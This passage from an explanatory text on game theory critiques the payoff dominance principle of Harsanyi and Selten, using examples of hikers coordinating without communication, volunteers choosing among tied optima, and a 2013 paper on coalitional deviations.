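In their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, John Harsanyi and Selten argued that rational players should not settle on an equilibrium if another one is better for all of them. This principle, called payoff dominance, selects the optimum in a common-cost game that has only one, so the hikers could meet at the hut without a phone. The case for it is strong when costs are shared, because every player can work out which profile is best, knows that the others can too, and knows that nobody would gain from a different outcome.

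However, the hut is the better choice for a hiker only if the other goes there with probability above 7/16. Payoff dominance assumes this confidence without explaining it. One phone message would be enough to create it, because neither hiker has any reason to lie. Without a phone, each has to guess how the other reasons, and past behaviour may mislead them. For example, players who have reached (1, 1) in the pair game by descent have seen each other choose 1, but moving to 3 helps a player only if the other does so at the same time with probability above 7/18.

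Such doubts matter more when there is a safe option. Suppose either hiker can call a rescue team, which ends the search after 4 hours whatever the other does. Going to the hut is then better than calling only if the other hiker goes there with probability above 2/3. It is an equilibrium for both to call, and this equilibrium is perfect if a hiker who makes a mistake is equally likely to go to the hut or the bridge. The hikers could do better only by changing their choices together.

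The principle also doesn't determine what players should do when optima are tied. In the example where ten of 20 volunteers should come to an event, any group of ten is optimal if travel costs nothing, and volunteers who can't talk to each other have no way to agree on one of the 184,756 possible groups. In other games, such as number partitioning, the players may be unable to compute an optimum.

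*Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2013) raises a similar objection to predicting the best equilibrium in general games. Players need significant cooperation to find and reach that equilibrium, yet the definition of an equilibrium allows only single players to deviate. If players can cooperate, groups should be able to deviate as well. In a common-cost game, players who can all agree on a move will reach the optimum anyway. Payoff dominance therefore matters only when players can't all agree, but it assumes that they choose as if they could.
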